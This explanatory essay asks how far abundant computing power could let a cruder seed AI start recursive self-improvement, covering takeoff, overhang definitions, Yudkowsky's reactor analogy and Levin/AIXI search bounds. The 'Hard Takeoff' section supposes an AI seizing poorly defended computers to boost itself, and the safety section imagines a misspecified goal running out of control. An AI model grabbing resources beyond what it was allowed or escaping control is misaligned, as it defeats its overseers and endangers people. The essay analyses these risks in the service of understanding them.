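# Hardware overhang and how sophisticated a self-improving AI must be at the start

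## What are a seed AI and a hardware overhang?

A seed AI is an initial program built to improve its own design, and to get better at doing so, until it no longer needs its builders. A hardware overhang exists if, when someone first writes the software for a powerful AI, there is already far more computing hardware than the AI needs to run. Writers in the small literature on how machines might overtake people have often connected the two ideas, since plentiful computing power might allow the first program to be cruder than it would otherwise have to be. People use nearly all of the terms involved in more than one sense, so it is hard to ask how much cruder the program could be, and in what respect, before defining them.

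### Self-improvement and takeoff

The idea of self-improving machines goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

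The name "seed AI" came later. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, a message to a mailing list, wrote that he had invented the term, and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture, the overall organisation of its parts. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again. Yudkowsky expected this to go on until the AI either reached the limits of the available hardware or became intelligent enough to create nanotechnology. Hardware was therefore part of the idea from the beginning, as a limit on how far the cycle could run. The 1999 definition leaves open whether more hardware would also let the cycle start with a less sophisticated AI.

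Recursive self-improvement is the cycle in which each improvement to a system makes it better at finding further improvements. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises the capacity to improve rather than performance at tasks. For example, a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, can optimise its own code and become faster. But speed doesn't make it better at optimising, so it finds little or nothing new when it processes itself again. The *Recursive Self-Improvement* entry in the reference pages of LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, counts human progress as non-recursive self-improvement. Each generation gets further because it inherits more knowledge, but it works with the same brain as the last.

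Recent papers describe more than one program editing itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows the loop to run through a research arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and machines, as long as the gains of one round add to the capacity for the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes AI that builds an entirely new AI, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists routes other than better code, such as better training data and a division of labour among many specialised agents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out a drawback of such broad usage. If a technology only has to contribute to its own improvement, almost every technology since the dawn of humanity would qualify, while a narrow usage covers only a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

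The drift happened because neural networks revived the subject, even though LessWrong's entry had listed them among the systems that would have a harder time improving themselves. The entry's other example was large hand-coded projects such as Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that engineers entered piece by piece. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that today's leading systems, with their abilities in programming, mathematics, research and long stretches of coherent work, make recursive self-improvement seem plausible for the first time, and that AI companies are starting to pursue it. A seed built from such a system would be a trained model together with its scaffold, the ordinary program that gives the model tools, memory, tests and instructions. It might never modify its own source code in Yudkowsky's sense, but it could write the training code for its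 successor.

Whether a cycle of self-improvement keeps itself going depends on how many further improvements each one leads to. If the average is *r*, a single initial improvement yields 1 + *r* + *r*² + … in all, which comes to 2 when *r* is 0.5 and to 10 when *r* is 0.9. When *r* reaches 1, the sum grows without limit. This is the self-improvement threshold, where each improvement leads on average to at least one more without human help. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a similar reproduction number and places the transition at a boundary of stability in the whole AI-assisted research system, rather than at a particular level of intelligence. If that is right, the same AI could be above the threshold in one laboratory and below it in another with fewer machines or slower experiments. Good's "unquestionably" was also too strong, because in the models in *The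 Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an explosion may not happen if ideas get harder to find or if some part of the loop becomes a bottleneck.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives his scale, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a fast one can take as little as minutes. Here, a sharp takeoff means one that takes months or less. Bostrom also defined a "crossover", the point after which most of what drives further growth in the AI's intelligence comes from the AI itself. An AI may pass this point and still improve slowly.

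### Two meanings of overhang

The most commonly cited definition of a hardware overhang comes from AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI. Its *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines an overhang as a situation in which the world already has enough hardware to run many copies of a powerful AI when the software for it is finished. If people then use that hardware for AI, many such systems will probably be running almost as soon as the first one. If the software is instead finished early, while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI will be expensive and stay rare.

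LessWrong's entry on "computing overhang" focuses on how inefficiently people have used existing machines, while AI Impacts focuses on how many machines there are. In the LessWrong entry, the term means that new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before, which can happen when the old algorithms were poor.

Either can hold without the other. Let the world's hardware be measurable in units, and suppose that engineers have a method that needs 10 units for each copy of a powerful AI. The programming drags on for ten years, and meanwhile chip factories raise the world's stock from 10 units to 1,000. On the day the software finally works, 100 copies can run. That is a hardware overhang, although no algorithm has become any more efficient. Now suppose instead that the stock is 1,000 units and the best known method needs a million units per copy, until someone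 finds an algorithm that needs only 1,000. Existing hardware goes a thousand times further than it did, which meets LessWrong's general definition, yet one copy occupies every machine on Earth. (When the entry turns to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person, it adds that such systems could run on a small fraction of the available hardware. With that addition it comes close to AI Impacts' meaning. The general definition does not require it.)

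The entry's example comes from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. A benchmark production-planning problem could be solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. This is good evidence that software can leave much room for improvement on the same machines, but weaker evidence for a sudden jump, because the gain took fifteen years and concerns one kind of problem.

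Room to improve its algorithms is especially valuable to a self-improving program. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that a gain in software efficiency applies to all existing hardware, while a gain in hardware efficiency applies only to new hardware. An AI that finds a way to do its work with a tenth of the computation has, in effect, ten times as many machines once the new code is running, whereas a better chip design doesn't help it until the chips are manufactured.

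The term has other meanings too. *Taboo compute overhang*, a LessWrong post, reports an informal survey of friends, who gave different answers when asked what it meant. A plurality thought it meant that sufficient hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post calls this concept useless, with some reason, because very little hardware would be enough given arbitrarily good methods, so whether hardware is sufficient depends on the state of the algorithms. It suggests instead that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. A commenter proposed separate definitions for before and after the arrival of AGI. Before AGI, the overhang would be the chance that someone finds the right algorithm while much larger training runs are still within reach. After AGI, it would be the gap between how much intelligence people first got out of a given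 amount of computation and how much the AI could get out of the same amount after improving the software. A seed AI would exploit this second kind of overhang, which is much closer to LessWrong's computing overhang than to AI Impacts' count of machines. It seems best to keep "hardware overhang" for AI Impacts' sense and to call the potential gains from software "room for better algorithms".

### What "sophisticated" can mean

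The sophistication of a seed is how much design the first program must contain. One way to measure it is by the length of the program. This is straightforward for software that people write by hand, but ambiguous for a trained neural network. The training code may be short, while the network may have billions of weights, the numbers that training sets. The size of such a seed therefore depends on whether one counts only the code its builders wrote or also the weights it needs to run.

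Sophistication can also mean how much the builders must understand about intelligence before they can write the AI. Modern methods can produce capable AIs without much of this understanding. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes AIs as "grown rather than crafted". Their builders know the growing procedure well but know much less about what it produces. Cyc, by contrast, was a very long program whose makers could read every entry, but it never came close to improving itself.

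The remaining measure is starting ability, what the program can do when the cycle begins. Sources differ widely on this. LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes a program that begins with "a minimal intelligence" and climbs to human level or beyond over many rounds. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts with a far more capable AI that can handle the entire development cycle without help, from formulating research questions and designing experiments to implementing, testing and refining new AI systems. Even human-level ability may not be enough. As J. S. Hall pointed out, even if people can eventually create an AI that is their equal, and that AI can create another equal, it does not follow that either can improve itself without limit.

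An argument that is sound for one of these measures can fail for another. Suppose someone argues that, with enough computing power, a short program could generate billions of candidate designs, test them all and keep whatever scores best. If this works, the builders need little code and perhaps little insight, though they still have to write the test. But it doesn't reduce the starting ability required. Blind search is not itself a skilled designer, so the program that begins improving itself is whatever the search finds, and that may need to be as good at AI research as before. Someone else might argue that a mediocre AI would suffice because thousands of fast copies would make up for the mediocrity of each. That argument concerns only starting ability and leaves open how much the builders must understand to make even a mediocre AI.

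### What the computing power is for

Compute is the amount of computation available or used. People measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in operations per second (FLOP/s). An AI developer uses compute to train models, run copies of finished models, and do research experiments. The developer can have plenty for one of these uses but too little for another.

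Training a large model takes a very large amount of computation, but the developer does it only once per model. Each running copy then needs a steady supply of computation for as long as it works. Suppose a cluster delivers 10²¹ FLOP/s, a model needs the whole cluster for three months of training, and one finished copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. When the training ends, the same cluster can run a million copies. devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, makes this argument for AGI built along the lines of today's large language models and arrives at millions of simultaneous copies. The If Anyone Builds It page makes the same point more generally, arguing that if compute to build an AI is scarce, then finishing one frees the hardware to run many. On this view, training itself creates a hardware overhang, even if there was no stock of unused machines beforehand. The number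 of copies depends on training still needing much more computation than running, and on how much computation each copy uses while it thinks.

A less obvious use of extra hardware is running experiments. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) noted that faster hardware not only raises the level and speed at which a given algorithm performs, but also lets researchers run more experiments, and a wider range of them, in the same time. For a self-improving system, this use determines how quickly it learns which of its ideas are good. A million copies of an AI researcher can produce a million proposals in an afternoon. But if testing each one means training a sizeable model, most will wait in a queue because there won't be enough hardware to test them all at once, even if there was plenty to run the copies.

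People often make two claims about spare hardware together, but the claims need separate evidence. The first is that spare hardware allows a less sophisticated program to serve as the seed. Yudkowsky has argued for a version of this, in which more hardware reduces how much builders need to understand. The second, which concerns Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg, is that spare hardware speeds up what happens after a seed exists. Even if no amount of hardware makes the first program easier to write, that program could still spread to a million copies within a day of working. The first effect can even limit the second. If builders make up for a crude design by using more computation, and the program still needs most of the world's hardware to run, it will have little room to expand until it makes itself more efficient.

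## Why might more computing power let a cruder program start improving itself?

The argument that more hardware can make up for cruder design comes mainly from two texts by Yudkowsky. In 1998 he asked how much computing power a program needs before it can keep improving itself, and in 2008 he asked how much its programmers have to understand.

### Power, efficiency and intelligence

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) responds to the philosopher Max More, who doubted that human-level AI would quickly become far more than human. He relates three quantities: power is the raw computation available to the AI, intelligence is what the AI can do with it, and efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets out of a given amount of power. A more intelligent AI is better at optimising its own code, so gains in intelligence feed back into efficiency. Power stays roughly fixed in the short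 term, or at least has a ceiling, which could be as high as the computing power of the entire internet.

An AI gets stuck at a bottleneck if its successive gains in intelligence shrink too fast. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the AI has passed what Yudkowsky called the "Transcend Point", which is essentially the self-improvement threshold.

Yudkowsky thought that starting self-improvement almost certainly takes some minimum of computing power, and that raw power might matter as much as all the details of architecture. He gave the example that a superintelligence might be able to write a program that starts improving itself on a Mac Plus, a 1980s desktop computer, but probably no human could. The hardware needed therefore depends on the programmer's skill, and a less skilled programmer might succeed with a more powerful machine.

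He then asked how much computing power a seed AI would need. Programmers who imitate the brain without knowing how it is organised might waste most of their computation, and need a hundred times the brain's power for a crude, "almost unconscious" seed. Or programmers might be more efficient than the process that wires up brains, and get human-equivalent ability from a tenth of the brain's power.

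A cruder program is worse at finding improvements but has more of them to find, so the crude seed has better prospects once it gets going. If it learns to use its hardware as efficiently as a brain does, its old level of intelligence takes up only 1% of the machine, and the other 99% becomes free. The efficient seed already fills its small machine, and Yudkowsky thought it might stay at about human level for years, through two or three doublings of computing power, before it broke through.

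In a message to a mailing list that September, Yudkowsky put numbers on the trade-off between hardware and effort. Given as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he thought he could build an AI with more than human scientific ability within five years. With substantially less power, he would probably need ten. These figures reflect his confidence in himself rather than any measurement. He has since said that he considers everything he produced in or before 2002 completely obsolete, but the idea of a trade-off between hardware and design also appears in his later work.

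### From minimum hardware to minimum understanding

Yudkowsky (2008) restated the idea in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He called it "extremely questionable" that large computers are what makes AI possible. He argued that futurists talk about hardware because its progress is easy to measure, while progress in understanding intelligence is not. He proposed that AI requires a minimum level of understanding among researchers, rather than a minimum amount of hardware, and that better hardware lowers this level. In the extreme case, natural selection produced human intelligence with no understanding, through a vast amount of trial and error.

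According to the chapter, more computing power makes it easier to use brute force and to combine techniques that work but that nobody understands well. Suppose an engineer doesn't know which of a thousand ways of connecting a program's memory to its planner will work. If each trial takes a month, she needs a theory to narrow the options, but if each takes a second, she can try them all in about 17 minutes and needs only to recognise a good result.

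Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that more computing power can also give researchers a reason to keep improving an algorithm. On a very weak computer, the first version may perform so badly that small improvements to it aren't worth making, while the same improvements would be worthwhile on a stronger one. He thinks something similar holds for evolution. In his view, if our ancestors had been limited to spider-sized brains, better mental algorithms would have benefited them so little that many might never have evolved.

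The 2008 version is harder to turn into a forecast. If AI needed a fixed amount of hardware, one could predict when it would arrive by extending a graph of chip performance. By 2013 Yudkowsky considered such attempts pointless, because the return on hardware changes whenever algorithms improve, so there is no constant threshold to calculate. By the same reasoning, even if more hardware lowers the understanding required, one can't say by how much.

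### The reactor analogy

More computing power would presumably help any AI somewhat, but it might also make the difference between an AI that improves a little and stops and one that keeps going. Yudkowsky explains why using the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The reactor's key number is *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. Adding uranium raises *k*, because each neutron has more uranium to pass through before it escapes. The team built the reactor in layers, and Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. In the first critical reaction, *k* was 1.0006.

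Whether an AI crosses the self-improvement threshold depends on *k*, the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. If *k* is 0.9994, one initial improvement yields about 1,667 in all. If *k* is 1.0006, the total has no limit. Someone watching the first few dozen improvements could hardly tell the two programs apart.

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), a blog post, applies this to hardware. He imagines an AI on a thousand processors that is improving itself so slowly that the changes it already has in mind will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents a larger cluster. With 10,000 times the computing power, it might improve itself only 10 times faster. But each later improvement to its code runs on 10,000 times as much hardware, so it has a larger effect and is more likely to lead to others. More hardware could therefore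 take the AI over the threshold without any change in its design, much as more uranium did for the reactor.

Yudkowsky himself called the analogy "inexact" in *Cascades Cycles Insight*. One problem is that *k* counts improvements but not how long they take. Fermi's reactor took two minutes to double its output only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting those late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. *Why AI may not foom*, a critical post on LessWrong, also objects that how minds work is poorly described as a flurry of insights that either dies out or grows exponentially. This objection seems fair, because neutrons are all alike, whereas one improvement to an AI may be worth a thousand others, so the average number of improvements may mean very little.

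### A toy model of the trade

The analogy shows how hardware could matter, but not how much cruder it would allow the seed to be. A toy model helps here, though it is only an illustration and appears in none of these texts. Let *s* be the sophistication of the seed and *H* the amount of hardware, and suppose that

k = c × s^a × H^b

where *c* is a constant, and *a* and *b* set how strongly *k* responds to sophistication and to hardware. At the threshold *k* equals 1, so the sophistication required is

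s = c^(−1/a) × H^(−b/a)

The required sophistication therefore falls as hardware grows, at a rate that depends only on the ratio *b/a*. A thousandfold increase in hardware halves the required sophistication if the ratio is 0.1 and divides it by 1,000 if the ratio is 1. The table gives the factor by which the required sophistication falls.

| Growth in hardware | b/a = 0.1 | b/a = 0.25 | b/a = 1 |
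|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.3 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 5.6 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 times | 4.0 | 32 | 1,000,000 |

The answer depends on this ratio, and the sources support very different values. The guess in *Hard Takeoff* that 10,000 times the hardware brings a tenfold speedup would make *b* about 0.25, if speed of self-improvement is a fair stand-in for *k*. With *a* equal to 1, that gives the middle column. *Why AI may not foom* models an AI's intelligence as the quality of its software multiplied by its hardware, which corresponds to a ratio of 1 and makes hardware a perfect substitute for design. The critic of fast takeoff therefore gives hardware more weight than Yudkowsky does, though neither value is based on measurement.

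Yudkowsky's best-known doubt concerns only *b*. In the 2008 chapter, he imagines that a promising prototype attracts $100 million of investment, which buys a thousand times as much supercomputing power. He doubts that this would buy "anything like a thousandfold increase in effective intelligence", but adds that such a doubt isn't reliable when nobody can do the calculation. Even if he is right and *b* is small, hardware could still be a good substitute for sophistication, because *a* might be small too. His 2013 judgement that hardware improvements in AI usually contribute less than software improvements does count against substitution. It would put the ratio of *b* to *a* below 1, though it doesn't establish how far below.

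The amount of extra hardware needed also depends on how close the program already is to the threshold. If *b* is 0.1, a program with *k* at 0.9994 needs only about 1.2% more hardware to reach 1.0006, but one with *k* at 0.5 needs 1,024 times as much to reach 1. Hardware looks powerful in the reactor example partly because Fermi's team had already stacked 56 layers.

The model has at least two weaknesses. Sophistication has no natural unit, so the ratio depends on whether *s* stands for the length of the program, the understanding of its builders or its ability at the start. The formula also implies that any program, however crude, could start improving itself with enough hardware. Yudkowsky doesn't believe that, because of what a seed must be able to do and how its parts fit together.

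### Does easier AI mean easier self-improving AI?

The 2008 argument is about building an AI. To apply it to a seed AI, one has to assume that an AI that is easier to build will also be able to improve AI. Humans are a partial counterexample, since we are intelligent but have never rewritten our own brains.

An AI built by brute force might be in a similar position, since builders who don't understand its design can't explain it to the AI. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* raised a version of this worry that fits today's neural networks rather well. He expected the code of a working AI to be short and already well optimised, and most of its mind to consist of a huge number of learned coefficients. Such an AI might be unable to reorganise itself, though he allowed that it could still build a better successor. Another commenter replied that for an AI, building a better AI and improving itself are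 practically the same thing. That seems right as far as keeping the cycle going is concerned. But the AI would have to be competent at AI research to design a better successor, and an AI that is easy to build won't necessarily have that competence.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky suggests that mice would have a hard time doing better than chance at modifying mice. He takes seriously the possibility that an AI would likewise contribute little to its own improvement until it is good enough to do computer science, however much computation a research project can afford. Human researchers would then have to do nearly all of the work up to that point. More hardware might make their job easier, but it wouldn't lower the level of ability the AI needs to take over from them.

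On the other side, he argues that an AI could combine middling intelligence with a large amount of search. It might make cleverer changes than natural selection and try many more of them than human engineers can. It could also use each gain to look for the next. Natural selection couldn't do that. After producing *Homo erectus*, it did not use *Homo erectus* to plan further mutations. His median guess was that starting an intelligence explosion takes much more than an improved optimising compiler or genetic algorithm, but significantly less than a fast, massively parallel copy of the mathematician John von Neumann. He acknowledged that he based this mostly on ignorance, and the range covers nearly everything in dispute. In a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he wrote that most AIs won't take off, and that a self-improving loop can stall for a billion years if its output is flat or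 bounded.

### Can power make up for a lack of architecture?

In 1998 Yudkowsky expected architecture to be the main obstacle. An AI must understand its own architecture to design new abilities; otherwise it can only tune the parts it already has. He thought a stuck AI might sometimes get through by "brute time", making its searches ten times wider or deeper, though it would then run ten times slower. But he warned that this may not be enough if the AI is stuck for deep architectural reasons.

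*Hard Takeoff* argues that with a "stupid" algorithm, several orders of magnitude more computing power produce only a linear gain in performance. Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't fear the hand-built database Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. In the toy model, *b* would be close to zero for a program like Cyc, so it can't be the same for every design. Extra hardware would start to replace sophistication only once the program was sophisticated enough to use it.

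*Why AI may not foom* gives another reason to expect such a minimum. If a programmer spends 5% of her time looking through code, a perfect tool for this will make her only about 5% faster. Likewise, if an AI's intelligence is spread evenly over many modules, a large improvement to one of them does little for the whole. A crude seed that knows how to improve only a few of its modules would soon run out of useful improvements to make. A faster computer would run all the modules faster, but the seed would still not know how to improve the others.

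Hardware alone might still be enough. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that an AI design might go from below the threshold to above it "just by adding vastly more computing power", though he saw very little way to estimate the probability. He was considering a design that is already capable of significant self-improvement, which an incautious group then runs on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. This claim is much narrower and more plausible than the claim that hardware can replace the capacity for self-improvement.

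### What the chimpanzee comparison can show

The only evidence in these texts about how far hardware raises general intelligence comes from brains. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky says that human brains are three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and that the human prefrontal cortex, the region most associated with planning, is six times as large. He infers that software matters more than hardware, but also that small increases in hardware can support large improvements in software. The second inference suggests that more machines might help a seed AI, but in the human case the software improved as well.

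His 2013 treatment is more cautious. He now puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but says most of the difference between the species is almost certainly in the algorithms. Organs can change size quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done so much sooner. The comparison does count against the idea that each step up in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware. But it provides almost no evidence of what happens when hardware grows and the algorithms stay the same, which is needed to estimate *b*.

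Yudkowsky also argues from the fossil record that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable during human evolution. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation had let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, the brain should have evolved to be smaller and use less energy. Instead, brains grew. If AI is similar, sophisticated programs gain most from extra hardware, which would leave less scope for using hardware to make up for a crude program.

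It may also matter whether the hardware goes into one larger mind or many separate ones. A human brain has about the volume of four chimpanzee brains, but, as *Hard Takeoff* points out, four chimpanzees are not equivalent to a human. Yudkowsky thinks a thousand scientists who talk to each other are similarly no match for one mind that has read everything they have and can connect it directly. If so, running thousands of copies of a mediocre AI may be a poor way to make up for its mediocrity. The comparison is loose, however, because copies of an AI could share knowledge far more fully than chimpanzees or scientists can.

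### Cheap hardware and safety

Yudkowsky drew a corollary from the 2008 argument that doesn't depend on the exact rate of exchange. More computing power makes it easier to build an AI without understanding it, but he saw no obvious reason why it should help make the AI "Friendly", his word for an AI that can be trusted to benefit people. Cheaper hardware therefore makes it easier to succeed at the first task and fail at the second, the one combination he considered unacceptable. ("Easier", he added, "but thankfully not easy.")

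An example from elsewhere in the chapter helps explain why brute force is less useful for goals than for abilities. Suppose the builders train a network to recognise smiling faces, then give the AI the goal of producing whatever the network classifies as a smile. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so the goal appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiley faces, if the network accepts those too. Brute force can find a program that passes a test, which is enough for many abilities. For goals, the builders need to know how the AI will behave in situations they can't yet test, and more trials of the same kind don't show them that.

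A careful project may also need a more sophisticated seed than a careless one. In 2013 Yudkowsky suggested that careful builders might require the AI to prove that a change to itself is correct before making it, so that the important qualities of its design survive. The AI would then have to be good at computer science before its builders let it modify itself. He expected this requirement to delay some kinds of self-improvement considerably and to put the careful project at a significant disadvantage to less cautious competitors, even if the careful project had more hardware or smarter researchers.

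## In theory, how much program design can computing power replace?

The toy model of hardware and sophistication left open how much of one can replace the other. Theoretical computer science gives a fairly exact answer for one extreme case, where the builders can test whether a program is the one they want but know nothing else about it. With unlimited computing power, they would hardly need to design anything, because a very short program could try every possible program until one passed the test. But this search takes a great deal of computing power.

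### Levin's universal search

A search can test programs by running them all side by side and giving each a share of the time. Trying them one after another doesn't work, because some run forever and no general method can tell which. Leonid Levin proved in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) that for any problem whose solutions are easy to check, there is an algorithm as fast as the best possible one, up to a constant factor. In *Hardness of Search Problems*, he recalls that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov thought this result too abstract and straightforward to publish. Kolmogorov supported the paper on condition that Levin add his results on what are now called NP-complete problems, which became much better known.

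Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, sets out the algorithm roughly as follows:

1. Set a time budget *t* of 2 steps.
2. Take every program up to log2(*t*) bits long, and run each program of length *l* for *t*/2^*l* steps.
3. If a program produces an answer that passes the test, stop.
4. Otherwise double *t* and return to step 2.

A 10-bit program therefore gets 1/1,024 of the budget, and an 11-bit program gets half of that. The algorithm encodes programs so that none is the beginning of another, which ensures the shares never add up to more than the whole budget.

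Suppose the program that works is 10 bits long and needs 1,024 steps, including the time to check its answer. It first gets that many steps when the budget reaches 2^20. The rounds up to that point add up to just under 2^21, so the search takes about 2.1 million steps to do what the program does in 1,024. In general, the search takes about 2^(*l*+1) times as long as the program it finds, where *l* is the program's length in bits. This factor stays the same however large the problem is, which is why the algorithm counts as optimal. But for a 100-bit program, the factor is about 2.5 × 10^30.

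Levin complexity measures how hard something is to find in this way. For a string *x*, such as the code of a seed AI, it is

Kt(x) = the minimum, over all programs p that output x, of length(p) + log2(running time of p)

Levin search needs roughly 2^Kt(*x*) steps to produce *x*. One more bit of program adds as much to the exponent as one doubling of running time. If a 40-bit program takes 2^60 steps to write out the seed, and a 70-bit program takes 2^20, their exponents are 100 and 90. Finding and running the longer program therefore takes about a thousandth as many steps, although the shorter one contains less design.

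### A short program for general intelligence

Levin search handles one well-defined problem at a time. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Marcus Hutter extended the approach to an agent that acts in an unknown environment and tries to collect as much reward as possible. His ideal agent, AIXI, considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones, but no computer can run it. A computer could in principle run a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to *l* bits long that take at most *t* steps in each cycle of acting and observing.

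*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the procedure in detail. AIXItl first goes through every possible proof up to a chosen length. It keeps each program that one of these proofs shows will never overstate the reward it can expect, then discards the programs that are too long. In each cycle it runs all the remaining programs, each of which outputs an action and an estimate of the expected reward, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Without the proof requirement, a useless program that always output an enormous estimate would be chosen every time.

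By Hutter's measure, AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any program within its length and time limits whose claims have a short enough proof. AIXItl is very short because its length grows only with the logarithm of those limits. So if any practical program can be intelligent, a very short program can apparently match it.

AIXItl's computation time per cycle is proportional to 2^*l* × *t*, where *l* is the maximum length in bits of the programs it considers and *t* is the maximum time each can run per cycle. If the best program is only 1,000 bits (125 bytes) long, AIXItl takes about 10^301 times as long as that program to choose each action. The initial search through proofs takes time proportional to 2 to the power of the proof length, and Hutter expected the proofs to be much longer than the programs. He thought a direct implementation would be possible, at best, in toy environments.

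Searching through proofs can change when the extra computation happens. Another of Hutter's algorithms solves any well-defined problem at most five times slower than the fastest provably correct program, plus some additional time that doesn't grow as fast as the problem does. But part of that additional time is exponential in the length of a proof. Chedid claims to reduce this to the square of the proof's length. However, his algorithm doesn't look at a proof of length *n* until its time limit has reached at least 2^*n*, so the time needed is still exponential. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a self-rewriting design, also relies on finding proofs.

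### One bit for each doubling

Suppose the builders write most of a seed AI themselves and leave the last *n* bits to blind search. There are 2^*n* ways to fill in those bits, so each doubling of compute lets the builders leave out one more. A billion is about 2^30, so a billionfold increase in computing power saves them about 30 bits of design, which is less than four bytes, or enough for three letters of ordinary text.

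A cluster delivering 10^21 operations per second performs about 2^95 of them in a year. Even if each trial took a single operation, the cluster could supply fewer than 12 bytes of the design. The builders would also need to test whether each candidate can improve AI, and a serious test could take many operations. If it took 10^20, the cluster could try about 300 million candidates in a year and supply only 28 bits.

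If the seed is a million bits long, 30 bits is 0.003% of it. In the toy model, this corresponds to a ratio *b/a* of about 0.0000014, compared with 0.1 in the least favourable column of the table. The argument that hardware can replace design is therefore much weaker for blind search than even a sceptic might have guessed.

The calculation could be too pessimistic, because it assumes that only one way of filling in the missing bits works. If one in a thousand works, the search needs about a thousand trials, however many bits are missing. The difficulty of blind search depends on how rare working seeds are, which nobody knows. Program length also depends on the language, since a few bytes can do a lot if they call a powerful existing routine. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff suggested in 1985 that a machine could exploit this by storing its solutions to earlier problems and referring to them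 in later programs, as Chedid describes. If a 300-bit routine gets a 20-bit name, finding a program that uses it becomes 2^280 times easier.

### How a guide improves the rate

Blind search takes so much computation because it doesn't use failed attempts to choose what to try next. It rejects a program that almost works just as it rejects gibberish, and is no more likely to try similar programs afterward. Any information about which candidates are more promising reduces the computation needed.

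Levin tree search, introduced in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018), provides a way to calculate how much program design computing power can replace. It builds a solution through a series of choices, using a guide that assigns a probability to each option. The number of partial solutions it has to examine is at most about the number of choices divided by the probability that the guide assigns to the whole solution. Consider a solution that takes 100 choices between two options. If the guide has no information and gives each option 50%, the bound is about 10^32. If it gives the right option 90% every time, the bound falls to about 3.8 million. By this measure, the second guide is equivalent to more than 10^25 times as much hardware, and it supplies about 85 of the 100 bits needed to specify the solution.

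A trained language model can serve as the guide. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies Levin tree search to the reasoning steps that such a model proposes. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) prove more generally that the logarithm of the greatest speed-up training can give on a new task equals the information that the training data shares with the solution. Each bit of relevant information can therefore halve the search, and 30 bits can speed it up as much as a billionfold increase in hardware. Their theory covers only tasks with a reliable way to check answers, and they acknowledge that most real problems aren't purely of this kind.

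Signs of partial progress can help even more, because they increase how many bits of program design each doubling of compute can replace. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, consider a search tree 100 two-way choices deep, with 1,000 clues halfway down, only one of which lies on the way to the solution. Without the clues, a search needs about 2^100 steps. With them, it can find all the clues first and then search below each, which takes at most about 1,001 × 2^51 steps, or roughly 2^61. In the best case, with *q* useful stopping points, their algorithm reduces a search of *T* steps to about *q* times the *q*th root of *T*. Each doubling of compute then replaces about *q* bits instead of one.

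Training a neural network uses a different guide, the gradient, which shows whether slightly increasing each of the network's weights would raise or lower the error. Calculating it for every weight takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once, so training can improve a billion weights together, whereas blind search would have to guess them. Gradients work only if small changes to a candidate change its score gradually, so they give no guidance when a candidate can only pass or fail.

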